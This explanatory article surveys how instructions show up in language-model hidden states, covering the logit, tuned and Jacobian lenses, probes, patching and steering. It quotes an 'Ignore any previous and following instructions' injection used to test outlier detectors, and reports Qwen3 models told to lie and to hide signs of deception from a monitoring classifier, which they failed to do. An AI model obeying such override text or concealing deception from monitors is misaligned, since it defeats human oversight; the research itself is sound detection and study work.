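# How prompt instructions are represented in a language model's activations: the logit lens, probes and their limits

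## What a prompt changes inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the prompt, which is the text a developer or user supplies. If "Answer in French" is added before a question, a model that would have replied in English replies in French, even though its weights are the same. The instruction must therefore change the values the model computes between receiving the prompt and producing the answer. Researchers call these intermediate values activations, and they mostly study one kind, called hidden states. Each hidden state is a vector, or long list of numbers, and the model computes one for every piece of text in the prompt after every layer of the network.

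To see where these vectors come from, suppose a developer has written the system instruction "Answer in French." and a user asks "What is the capital of Japan?"

### From a chat to a row of vectors

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and continues it. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, explains how messages become that sequence. A chat template joins the messages into a single text and inserts control tokens, which are special markers that show where parts such as the system instruction and the user's question begin and end. For many models it also appends a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates differ even between models built from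 the same base model, and using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

The last token of a prompt is often not a word. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints the template for Qwen3, a family of open models. With "thinking" mode off, the template ends in a line break, and the model begins its answer from there.

A tokenizer splits the formatted text into tokens; "Answer in French." might become four tokens. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. At this stage, the vector for "French" is the same whether the word appears in an instruction about language or a question about cheese, and only later computation distinguishes the two uses.

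We write h(l,t) for the hidden state at layer l and position t. In a model with L layers, h(0,t) is the embedding and h(L,t) is the final hidden state.

### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage in a way that much later work builds on. It treats the vector at each position as a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its result to it, so the result stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

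A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, processes the result. With the notation of *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) adapted to h(l,t), the computation is:

```
a(l,t) = h(l-1,t) + Attention_l( h(l-1,1), ..., h(l-1,t) )
h(l,t) = a(l,t)   + MLP_l( a(l,t) )
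```

Here a(l,t) is just the halfway state. The formulas leave out normalization, a rescaling that keeps the vectors in a workable range.

Attention consists of many heads that run in parallel. At position t, a head computes a query vector from that position's state, and a key and a value for every position up to t. It compares the query with each key and turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, called the attention pattern. It then adds up the values, weighted by these proportions. Attention is the only way the word "French", near the start of the sequence, can affect later positions.

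Attention at position t takes inputs only from positions up to t, so later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. The hidden states over "Answer in French." are therefore the same whatever the user goes on to ask. But replacing "French" with "German" can change every hidden state from that word onward, including those over the question about Japan, even though its wording stays the same.

After the last layer, the model normalizes h(L,t) again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In the example, "La" (the start of "La capitale du Japon est Tokyo") should now have a higher probability than "The". The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the new position.

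Generated tokens join the context from which the model computes its later hidden states (*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, 2026). This makes it hard to separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of the answer so far. For example, once the model has generated "La capitale", those French words also make it more likely to continue in French. The effect of the instruction alone is easier to study in the prompt's activations, before the model generates the first word of the answer.

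### Two positions worth reading

A 500-token prompt produces 16,000 hidden states in a 32-layer model, not counting the embeddings. Most studies of instructions examine only a few of them, usually at the last instruction token or the last prompt token.

The last instruction token is the earliest position whose state can reflect the whole instruction. If the question comes afterwards, that state does not depend on the question. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, used prompts of this form, in which the last instruction token was always a full stop or a colon. They copied that token's hidden states into a run that contained the question without the instruction. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens, so the punctuation mark's states carried much of the information in the instruction.

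The last prompt token matters because the model computes the first word of the answer from h(L,t) at that position, so any effect the instruction has on that word has to reach that position by the final layer. Finding the layer where it arrives takes experiments. *KVComm* (2025) describes tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that removed or kept the hidden states of single tokens. The last token became the most critical one in later layers.

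*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) tested which layers and token positions carry an instruction. The prompts listed facts such as "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and then requested one of the two fields. Swapping the hidden state over the requested field's name flipped the answer in early layers, up to a fairly sharp boundary, and almost never beyond it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the state at the last prompt token had no effect before the boundary and some effect after it. The study used short prompts with one-word answers and three Llama models, so the exact depth may not carry over to messier instructions. But a claim that an instruction "is in the hidden states" needs to specify the layer and position.

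### What stays fixed and what the model computes afresh

A prompt changes the model's hidden states, attention patterns and final scores, which are specific to each run. The embedding matrix, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the MLP weights and the unembedding matrix stay the same throughout the chat and from one user to the next.

The keys and values also belong to the run, though they are easy to mistake for something more permanent, because software stores them. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains why it can. A token's representation never changes in response to later tokens, so its keys and values need computing only once, and each new token can look back at the stored copies. When the model in the example writes the sixth word of its French answer, it does not process "Answer in French." again. It attends to keys and values left over from the first pass. Clear the store,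 start a new chat without the instruction, and the model is back where it began. (Some theoretical work rewrites the effect of a context as an equivalent change of weights, but the stored parameters do not move.)

### Who can look

Each way of studying an instruction requires a certain kind of access to the model:

| Access | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Output text | Compare answers with and without the instruction |
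| Output probabilities | Measure how far the instruction shifts the next-token prediction |
| Hidden states | Train classifiers on them; measure distances among them |
| Hidden states, final normalization and unembedding matrix | Apply the logit lens, which treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one and lists the words it favours |
| Permission to overwrite hidden states during a run | Test whether the answer depends on them |
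| Gradients through the layers | Fit the Jacobian lens, which first estimates how an intermediate state affects the final layer |

Someone using a commercial chatbot has only the access described in the top row of the table. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of no closed model whose provider releases its internal states. At most, some programming interfaces return probabilities for the tokens the model produced. Users often cannot see the full prompt either, since most providers put a hidden system prompt before the user's words. With an open-weight model, a researcher can download the parameters and record every vector. Public services such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric give access to models too large for a university's own machines.

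The public evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, many of them small by current standards. Developers can also examine the insides of their own closed models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, includes readings from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The model represents the instruction" can mean that information about the instruction is present in the hidden states, that the model uses this information, or that the instruction reorganizes how the model represents everything else. Each claim needs different evidence, and three techniques provide much of it.

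A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, such as whether the prompt asked for French or German. If it succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the label is decodable from those states.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to match the first run's, the copied state contained information that the model uses to produce its answer.

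Steering adds a chosen vector v to hidden states while the model runs, changing h(l,t) to h(l,t) + αv, where α sets the strength. If the answer changes, v can control behaviour, but this does not show whether the prompt normally works through v.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that, in seven model instances from four families, the language of the answer is linearly decodable and can be switched by steering along a compact direction. The control was uneven. English exerted a stronger pull than other languages, and heavy steering in late layers often made the text incoherent. A further experiment would be needed to show that the words "Answer in French" work by moving hidden states along that same direction.

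A model can represent a task without using that representation. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, already forms a compact representation of the task at the end of the instruction. They think it lacks the mechanism that lets this representation select how later layers process the question. A probe could therefore identify the task accurately from such a model's activations even if the model performed the task badly.

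Reorganization is a change in how a model's hidden states for many inputs relate to one another. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same set of texts or images under two different prompts and compared how the resulting hidden states were arranged. The hidden states for stories with the same emotion were closer together under a prompt about emotion than under a prompt about topic.

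An instruction can be easy to detect in a model's hidden states even if it changes the relations among those states very little. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 models with 20 system prompts. In the 14 smaller models, classifiers identified the category of the prompt with 97.8% accuracy on average, compared with 21% for guessing. The task was made easier by giving the classifiers the difference between hidden states with and without the prompt. Usama and Chang also scored how much each prompt altered the relations among hidden states. Persona prompts, such as "Shakespearean actor", crossed their threshold for a substantial change in about half of the layers, while safety prompts crossed it in 7%.

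Usama and Chang take this to mean that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them, which seems too strong. Their score subtracts the average from each set of hidden states before comparing them, so it cannot detect a prompt that shifts every state by the same vector. Steering uses this kind of uniform shift to change behaviour, so a prompt could have a large effect on the answer even if the measured reorganization is small.

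### The popular version

Online discussions of prompting often make a larger claim, that the right prompt creates a "topology" inside the model. The forum thread *LLM "curving" via prompting* is typical. Its opening post offers a prompt that supposedly sets up "gravity wells" in the model, in which "the topology attracts concepts, tokens and hidden dynamics", and attributes the effect to the model's "weight distribution". The post includes coloured maps. In the most useful reply, a commenter asks what the maps are computed from, since maps of generated text, hidden states and weights would support different conclusions.

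In mathematics, topology concerns features of shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces or holes. The claim could use the word in that sense or in one of several looser ones. Ordinary prompting changes a model's hidden states but not its weights. The open questions are which hidden states carry an instruction, whether the model's answer depends on them, and whether a prompt gives them any structure that can properly be called a topology.

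## The logit lens: reading hidden states as next-word predictions

The logit lens is a way to interpret the unlabelled numbers in a hidden state. It takes the model's output step, which normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This requires no training and only a few lines of code.

### How to apply the lens

A researcher runs the model on a prompt, such as "Answer in French." followed by the question about Japan, and records h(l,t), the hidden state at layer l and position t. The next steps are to apply the model's final normalization, multiply by W_U to get the scores, which researchers call logits, and convert the scores into probabilities:

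```
lens(l,t) = softmax( W_U · norm( h(l,t) ) )
```

The logit lens estimates what the model would predict for position t+1 if layer l were its last. Researchers usually apply it at every layer and position, then print the top token in each cell of a grid.

At the last layer, the formula is the model's own output step, so the lens must reproduce the real prediction exactly. This gives a simple check on the code. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of instructions that forbid a word, Rana (2026) had to correct a first version that normalized the final hidden state twice. The corrected version runs the check on every prompt.

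### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the largest version of GPT-2. That model has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each hidden state and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The test text was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract.

In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. For the text "an aut", one early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", while later layers correctly gave "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for some layers, but the model finally predicted a comma. The actual next word in the abstract is "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually already near the top of the ranking.

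The logit lens almost never showed the current input word, even just after GPT-2's first layer. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens would have shown that word if the hidden state still resembled its embedding.

Another test repeated a rare word. The text gave one meaning of "plasma", then began a similar sentence and stopped just before the word would appear again. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of "plasma" from the first sentence, in a form that the lens did not show at the position where the word was needed. At the first "plasma", the word kept a fairly high rank through the layers but not the top one, so a grid that prints only the top token would miss it. nostalgebraist suggested that this might be how the model keeps rare words available for copying.

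### Why it works, and what it assumes

Each layer adds its result to the residual stream. If u(k,t) stands for what layer k adds at position t, the final hidden state is

```
h(L,t) = h(l,t) + u(l+1,t) + ... + u(L,t)
```

The lens drops every u term and treats h(l,t) as the whole sum. This works well when the later additions are small or mostly strengthen an existing prediction. One reason to expect small additions, given by nostalgebraist, is that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes across the layers over one big change. Each layer also only adds to the vector it receives, so the same coordinates tend to keep the same meaning from layer to layer.

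The logit lens assumes that a direction in the vector means the same thing at layer 12 as it does at the output, but nothing guarantees this. nostalgebraist imagined a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates the whole vector arbitrarily. Such a network would lose no information and give the same answers, but the lens would produce gibberish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this assumption a critical limitation.

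### A worked example: "cat" and "chat"

Even when the coordinates never change, the lens can miss an instruction completely. Suppose a toy model has a three-word vocabulary, three numbers in each hidden state and no normalization. The rows of its unembedding matrix are cat (1, 0, 0), chat (1, 1, 0) and dog (-1, 0, 0), where "chat" is the French word for cat. The third coordinate of the hidden state means "answer in French".

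The prompt asks, in English, for the name of an animal that purrs, and adds that the answer should be in French. At a middle layer, the hidden state is (2, -1, 3). To get a word's score, multiply its row by the state, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. A later layer then adds two thirds of the third coordinate to the second:

| Layer | Hidden state | Score for "cat" | Score for "chat" | Score for "dog" | Top word |
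|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (2, -1, 3) | 2 | 1 | -2 | cat, with 72% |
| Later | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3 | -2 | chat, with 73% |

The instruction was present in the middle state as its largest number, the third coordinate. It didn't affect the lens's scores because all three words have a zero in that coordinate. If the prompt had asked for an answer in English and the state had been (2, -1, 0), the lens would have given the same scores. A classifier trained on the hidden states could easily tell the two prompts apart.

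A lens readout shows which next word the hidden state currently makes most likely, but the state can contain information even if no word for it appears in the readout. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, so few directions in the hidden state have exactly zero effect on every score. But a direction may change the scores so little, or so evenly, that the top of the ranking stays the same.

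This can happen even at the last layer, where a mismatch of coordinates can't be the cause. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. After further training, some of them failed to report a particular concept. Classifiers could still identify the concept from these models' own hidden states far more often than the 20% expected by chance, yet the concept's word could fail to rank highly in the final layer's scores.

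The top-ranked word also needs careful interpretation, because a word can rank first without being stored along its own direction. In the toy model, the first coordinate raises the scores of "cat" and "chat" equally, so it represents the animal rather than the English word. "Cat" ranks first at the middle layer only because the second coordinate lowers the score of "chat". The state (0.5, -4, 3) has a quarter as much of the "cat" direction as before and is nearly perpendicular to it, at 84 degrees. The scores are 0.5, -3.5 and -0.5, and "cat" again gets 72%, this time mainly because the other words' scores are so low.

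Guda (2026) makes this point about real models and offers some experimental support. For ten instruction-tuned models, Guda removed the direction of the predicted token from the hidden states, then found the directions in which they still varied most between prompts. Scrambling the state within those directions, about 70% of the way through the network, changed the next token for 64% of open-ended prompts, even though it left the predicted token's direction untouched. This was a heavy intervention because it disrupted the directions with the most variation, but it shows that much of what decides the next token can lie outside that token's own direction.

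Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. This seems less striking than Guda suggests, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular.

### Drift between layers and the tuned lens

The lens failed on other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and that keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in which even this version gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For a small version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and a small model from Meta's OPT family, the lens's top prediction was often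 the input token in more than half of the layers.

Belrose and colleagues also found that, averaged over a large sample of text, the lens gave some tokens more probability than the model's real output did. In most layers of the same GPT-Neo model, this bias was around 4 to 5 bits, where zero means that the two averages agree. By the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

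They proposed two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out. The coordinates may also change from layer to layer. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the farther apart two layers were, the less similar they were in which coordinates varied together, and this pattern often changed sharply at the end of the network.

The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector. Each layer gets its own:

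```
tuned(l,t) = softmax( W_U · norm( A_l · h(l,t) + b_l ) )
```

The vector b_l stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer. Training starts from a map that changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the ordinary logit lens. Training then adjusts the map, but not the model's weights, to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. This took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and less than an hour for all the layers of a model on one eight-GPU machine.

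In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer also tended to work almost as well on neighbouring layers, as one would expect if the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer. However, when *LatentLens* (2026) tried both lenses on image tokens in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder, the tuned lens was slightly better in one and worse in the other three.

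In one experiment, Belrose and colleagues gave a Pythia model multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added attack that began "Ignore any previous and following instructions and just print" and then supplied a wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the lens's probabilities for the possible answers. They then fitted outlier detectors to the probabilities from normal prompts only and tested whether the detectors could identify the attacked prompts.

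On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one such detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly with the tuned lens, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual the hidden state at a middle layer was, also scored 1.00 on BoolQ. On MC TACO, a set of questions about time, the simpler detector again scored 1.00, while the tuned lens reached at most 0.74. The malicious instruction was clearly detectable in the hidden states, but converting those states into answer probabilities sometimes lost part of that information.

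### Does a trained map reveal a prediction or compute it?

In the toy model, a tuned lens for the middle layer could learn a matrix that adds two thirds of the third coordinate to the second. This would turn (2, -1, 3) into (2, 1, 3), and the lens would output "chat" before the model had computed it. The prediction would be correct, but it would be a misleading description of the middle state because the matrix would have performed the later layer's computation.

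But if the later layer only re-expressed the same information in new coordinates, a matrix of the same kind would be a fair translation. We can't tell which of these happened by looking at the matrix.

Belrose and colleagues tried to limit this problem. They trained the map to match the model's own output rather than correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for adding knowledge that the model lacks. An affine map is also much simpler than the layers it replaces. They then found the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and erased them one at a time from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions whose erasure changed the lens's output most also tended to change the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

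This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on features that the model uses later, but it doesn't show that the model has already turned those features into a prediction. The "answer in French" coordinate would pass the same test, since erasing it would change both the tuned lens's reading and the final answer.

More recent work suggests that trained maps do sometimes predict the model's final output before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip to the final output and was less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting the steps in between. This fits the training objective, which *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes as recovering the model's eventual output.

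If a tuned lens outputs "chat" at layer 10, an affine map can predict the French answer from that layer. The layer therefore probably contains information about the instruction, which the logit lens might have missed. But the output is weak evidence that the model has selected the word by layer 10.

### How researchers use the lens on prompts now

Researchers still widely use the untrained logit lens, usually with more caution than in 2020. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a writing system, applies it only to the last ten layers and treats the readings as signs of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of causes.

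Rana used the lens to study an instruction that models often break. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction forbade that word. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered here from 0 to 27. At the position where the answer begins, the lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability from layer 0 through layer 21, whether or not the model then obeyed.

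After that, the results differed depending on whether the model obeyed. Among prompts where the forbidden word would otherwise have been very likely, its probability kept rising when the model disobeyed, and averaged 0.86 at the last layer. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22. The final gap is unsurprising, because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the model produced the word, and at the last layer the lens is the model's output, so the informative result is the depth at which the probabilities diverge.

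The instruction had an effect before layer 22. Rana also replaced single hidden states with those from a run without the prohibition. In the cases where the model disobeyed, doing this at layer 20 or 21 lowered the word's final probability by at least 0.05 on average. So the states at those layers contained something that mattered for the answer, although the lens still showed almost nothing. Even earlier, the instruction was available at other positions, and later layers could use it from there.

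Many studies use the logit lens to investigate which language a model works in before it answers. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied this in a 34-layer Gemma model without chat training. Their prompts gave five example translations, then a sentence to translate and the name of the target language. They copied the last prompt token's hidden state from one translation run into another, one layer at a time. When the copied state came from a run translating into English, most outputs switched to English from about layer 16. For other target languages, the switch mostly appeared only at layers 22 to 24, and usually in a smaller share of cases. A separate logit lens analysis, done without changing the model, gave results consistent with these depths.

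The name of the target language comes just before the position they tested, so the model can use it long before layer 22. As with "chat" in the toy model, a late switch does not mean that the instruction arrived late. The earlier switch to English did not depend on content. Up to layer 16, states copied from the translation of an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and the choice of sentence began to matter at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model defaults to English before it determines the content of its output. But the copied states came from prompts for translation into English, so the switch may partly reflect that instruction.

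In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for something like the toy model's third coordinate. Nadaf took the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense, and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to a model's hidden states made the model perform some tasks with more than 90% accuracy. Yet the vector didn't point towards any particular answer. When Nadaf applied the lens to it, the top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments such as "aber" and "oman". On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task, depending on the model.

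Nadaf's main comparison is less convincing. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though the lens almost never found the right answer in the unmodified model. The most extreme case was naming capital cities with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy with the vector was 88% but the lens put the right token in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time. That 5.6% came from layer 32, the last layer, where the lens shows the model's own prediction. So either the unmodified model was not about to answer with the expected token, or the scoring missed the answer. With the vector added, an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five or so tokens, whereas the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. The low lens score therefore does not show that the middle layers contained an answer that the lens missed.

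Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens. It closed only one of 14 such gaps, and Nadaf concluded that a difference in coordinates could not explain them. But this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so the test does not rule out rotated coordinates. In the toy model, it could not have moved the "answer in French" signal from the third coordinate to the second.

The logit lens can also find words that a model is using to work out an answer, even when they are not the next words in the text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the lens to large open models, including DeepSeek V3, on prompts padded with meaningless filler tokens. The tasks required an intermediate result, such as a number, a chemical element or a city. On tasks that split cleanly into steps, the lens could partly recover these results from the hidden states at the filler tokens.

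## Lenses that look beyond the next word

The logit lens decodes a middle layer's state as if it were the final one, and the tuned lens first predicts the final state from it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce now or at any later point. This suits instructions, which often have to influence text far from where they appear. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

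### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose a researcher changes one number in h(l,t) very slightly and runs the remaining layers. The final hidden state at position t changes a little, and so do the final states at later positions, because attention carries the change forward. For tiny changes, the final states shift in proportion to the change in h(l,t), so the effect can be described by a matrix called the Jacobian, the many-variable version of a derivative. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final state changes with one coordinate of h(l,t).

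The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects what that prompt happens to do with the state. To get at the model's general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions, over all later positions and over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each:

```
J_l = average of ∂h(L,t') / ∂h(l,t)  over samples, positions t, and t' ≥ t
jlens(l,t) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l · h(l,t) ) )
```

Each layer needs one matrix, which then works for any prompt. If J_l changes nothing, the formula is the ordinary logit lens.

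In the cat/chat example, the later layer feeds the "answer in French" coordinate into the one that favours "chat". The Jacobian records this effect, so the J-lens already reads "chat" from the middle state.

Here the J-lens behaves like a tuned lens and outputs a word that the model has not computed yet, but the two lenses give different results in real networks. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, explains why with the concept "basketball". The tuned lens is a map fitted to predict what the final layer will contain, so when the state contains "basketball", its prediction includes everything that usually goes with that concept. The J-lens uses a derivative, which only measures what slightly more "basketball" would add, and that change is too small to set off much further processing.

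One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens recovered that step more reliably than the other two lenses, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. Much of its advantage comes from counting later positions. According to the outside review, versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

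The J-lens gives every vocabulary token its own direction at each layer. Typically, about 25 of these directions are active above chance in a given state. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of all states that can be formed by combining a few of these directions with positive weights. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but their experiments on instructions don't depend on that comparison.

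### Telling a model what to think about

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers. Some middle layers gave words for the side task itself, such as "imagine" and "focused". In the last layers the readout switched to "edly", the fragment the model was about to write. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as the layers got deeper.

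In the larger version of this test, a trial counted as a success if the target topped the readout at any layer and any position in the copied text. This is a generous rule, but chance successes were rare, since the rate was close to zero when the prompt didn't mention the target. For the fruit and arithmetic kinds of task, the wording mattered as follows:

| Instruction | Example | How often the target topped the readout |
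|---|---|---|
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | Most often |
| Bare mention | The prompt names X and asks nothing about it | Only modestly less often |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a bare mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention |
| None | The prompt does not name X | Almost never |

The bare-mention row makes the citrus result less impressive, because most of the effect comes from having the topic in the prompt at all, and the instruction to concentrate adds a little. The "ignore" wording is better evidence of control, since it keeps the target below the level that a mention alone produces.

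The same caution applies to the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Sonnet 4.5's visible answer was just the count. The J-lens readout included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer and seem to track the model's progress. It also included "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness". These words are weak evidence of introspection, because the prompt contained "introspect", and mentioning a word can be enough to bring related words into the readout. The example is also a single prompt, chosen to illustrate the method.

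Where an instruction shows up can depend on the other instructions in the prompt. When the model was told to hold two topics in mind, citrus fruits and farm animals, both appeared at the same token about as often as expected if they were independent. A topic and a sum appeared together less often. At tokens where one was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, versus 29% in a control that compared separate prompts. A researcher who looked at one token could easily conclude that the model had dropped one of the two tasks.

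A question can also change the readout over a passage that follows it. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same story after a question asking either for the next word or when the events took place. The word "past" appeared in the readout over the story only after the question about time. The model still continued the story correctly in the past tense after the other question, so, as with the logit lens, information can be present even when the word for it is missing from the readout.

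Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction changes the model's representation of the text it applies to. They put the prompt "Imagine that the following code is written in Python" before a piece of JavaScript, and "Python" rose in the J-lens readout. They then took a direction that separates real Python from other code, removed the part that the J-lens can read, and found that the instruction barely moved the states along what remained.

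They repeated this with verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, using 24 texts for each property. The instruction raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but left the other measure within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved that measure by three to six standard deviations. The instruction seems to have added a label to the states without making the states for JavaScript resemble those for Python, at least along the one direction they tested for each property.

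### A forbidden thought, before and after chat training

Gurnee and colleagues also told models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. They compared a chat model with its base model on 40 concepts. Both models always copied the sentence perfectly. In nearly every trial, the concept reached the top five of the readout somewhere, whether the model had been told to think about it or not to.

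In the chat model, a word beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of the "don't think" trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". The paper's claim is rightly more cautious, since "damn" could be a response to the prohibition rather than to the failure. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because suppression hardly ever succeeded. A better test would include trials in which the concept stayed out of the readout, to see whether "damn" still appeared.

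Chat training also changed how early the model's reaction to a prompt appeared. In one prompt, a user says "all my pain is gone" after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a normal dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one. At the word "is", the chat model's readout contained "safe" for the normal dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, even though the two models later gave similar answers.

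In another comparison, an ordinary system prompt told the chat model to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, and "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They did not when the system prompt said that the assistant was Claude, and they never did in the base model. "Disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations, so its high ranking can't come from repeating a word in the prompt. The readout shows that the system instruction affects the model before the answer begins, but a reader could not work out from it what the instruction said.

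### The same kind of control in open models

Instructions to think about a word also affect the hidden states of open models, including very small ones. Researchers tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. For each word, they made a vector from the model's hidden states after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. While a model copied an unrelated sentence, its hidden states aligned more closely with the resulting vector when it was instructed to think about the word than when told not to.

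The gap showed no clear trend with model size. It exists even in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the cause may be simple. The instruction might mark the word as worth attending to, so that attention heads copy it to later positions. Nobody has confirmed this by tracing the heads involved.

In these models, "don't think" left the states near the baseline, often slightly above it. This looks milder than the near-total failure of suppression in Claude, but the measures differ. The open-model figures average over the whole copied sentence, while the J-lens test needed only one high rank at any token.

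The control also had limits. In a separate test, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B followed instructions to answer some questions wrongly while a classifier tested their states for signs of deception. Telling the models to suppress those signs did not make the classifier less accurate.

### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens can only show single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens got much worse at recovering an unspoken concept as the concept's name grew from one token to four. They tried a replacement that averages the model's states just before a given word in many passages. It handled long words as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

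The readout is also just a list that doesn't show how its entries relate. For example, the instructions "Answer in French, not German" and "Answer in German, not French" could in principle add the same two words to it.

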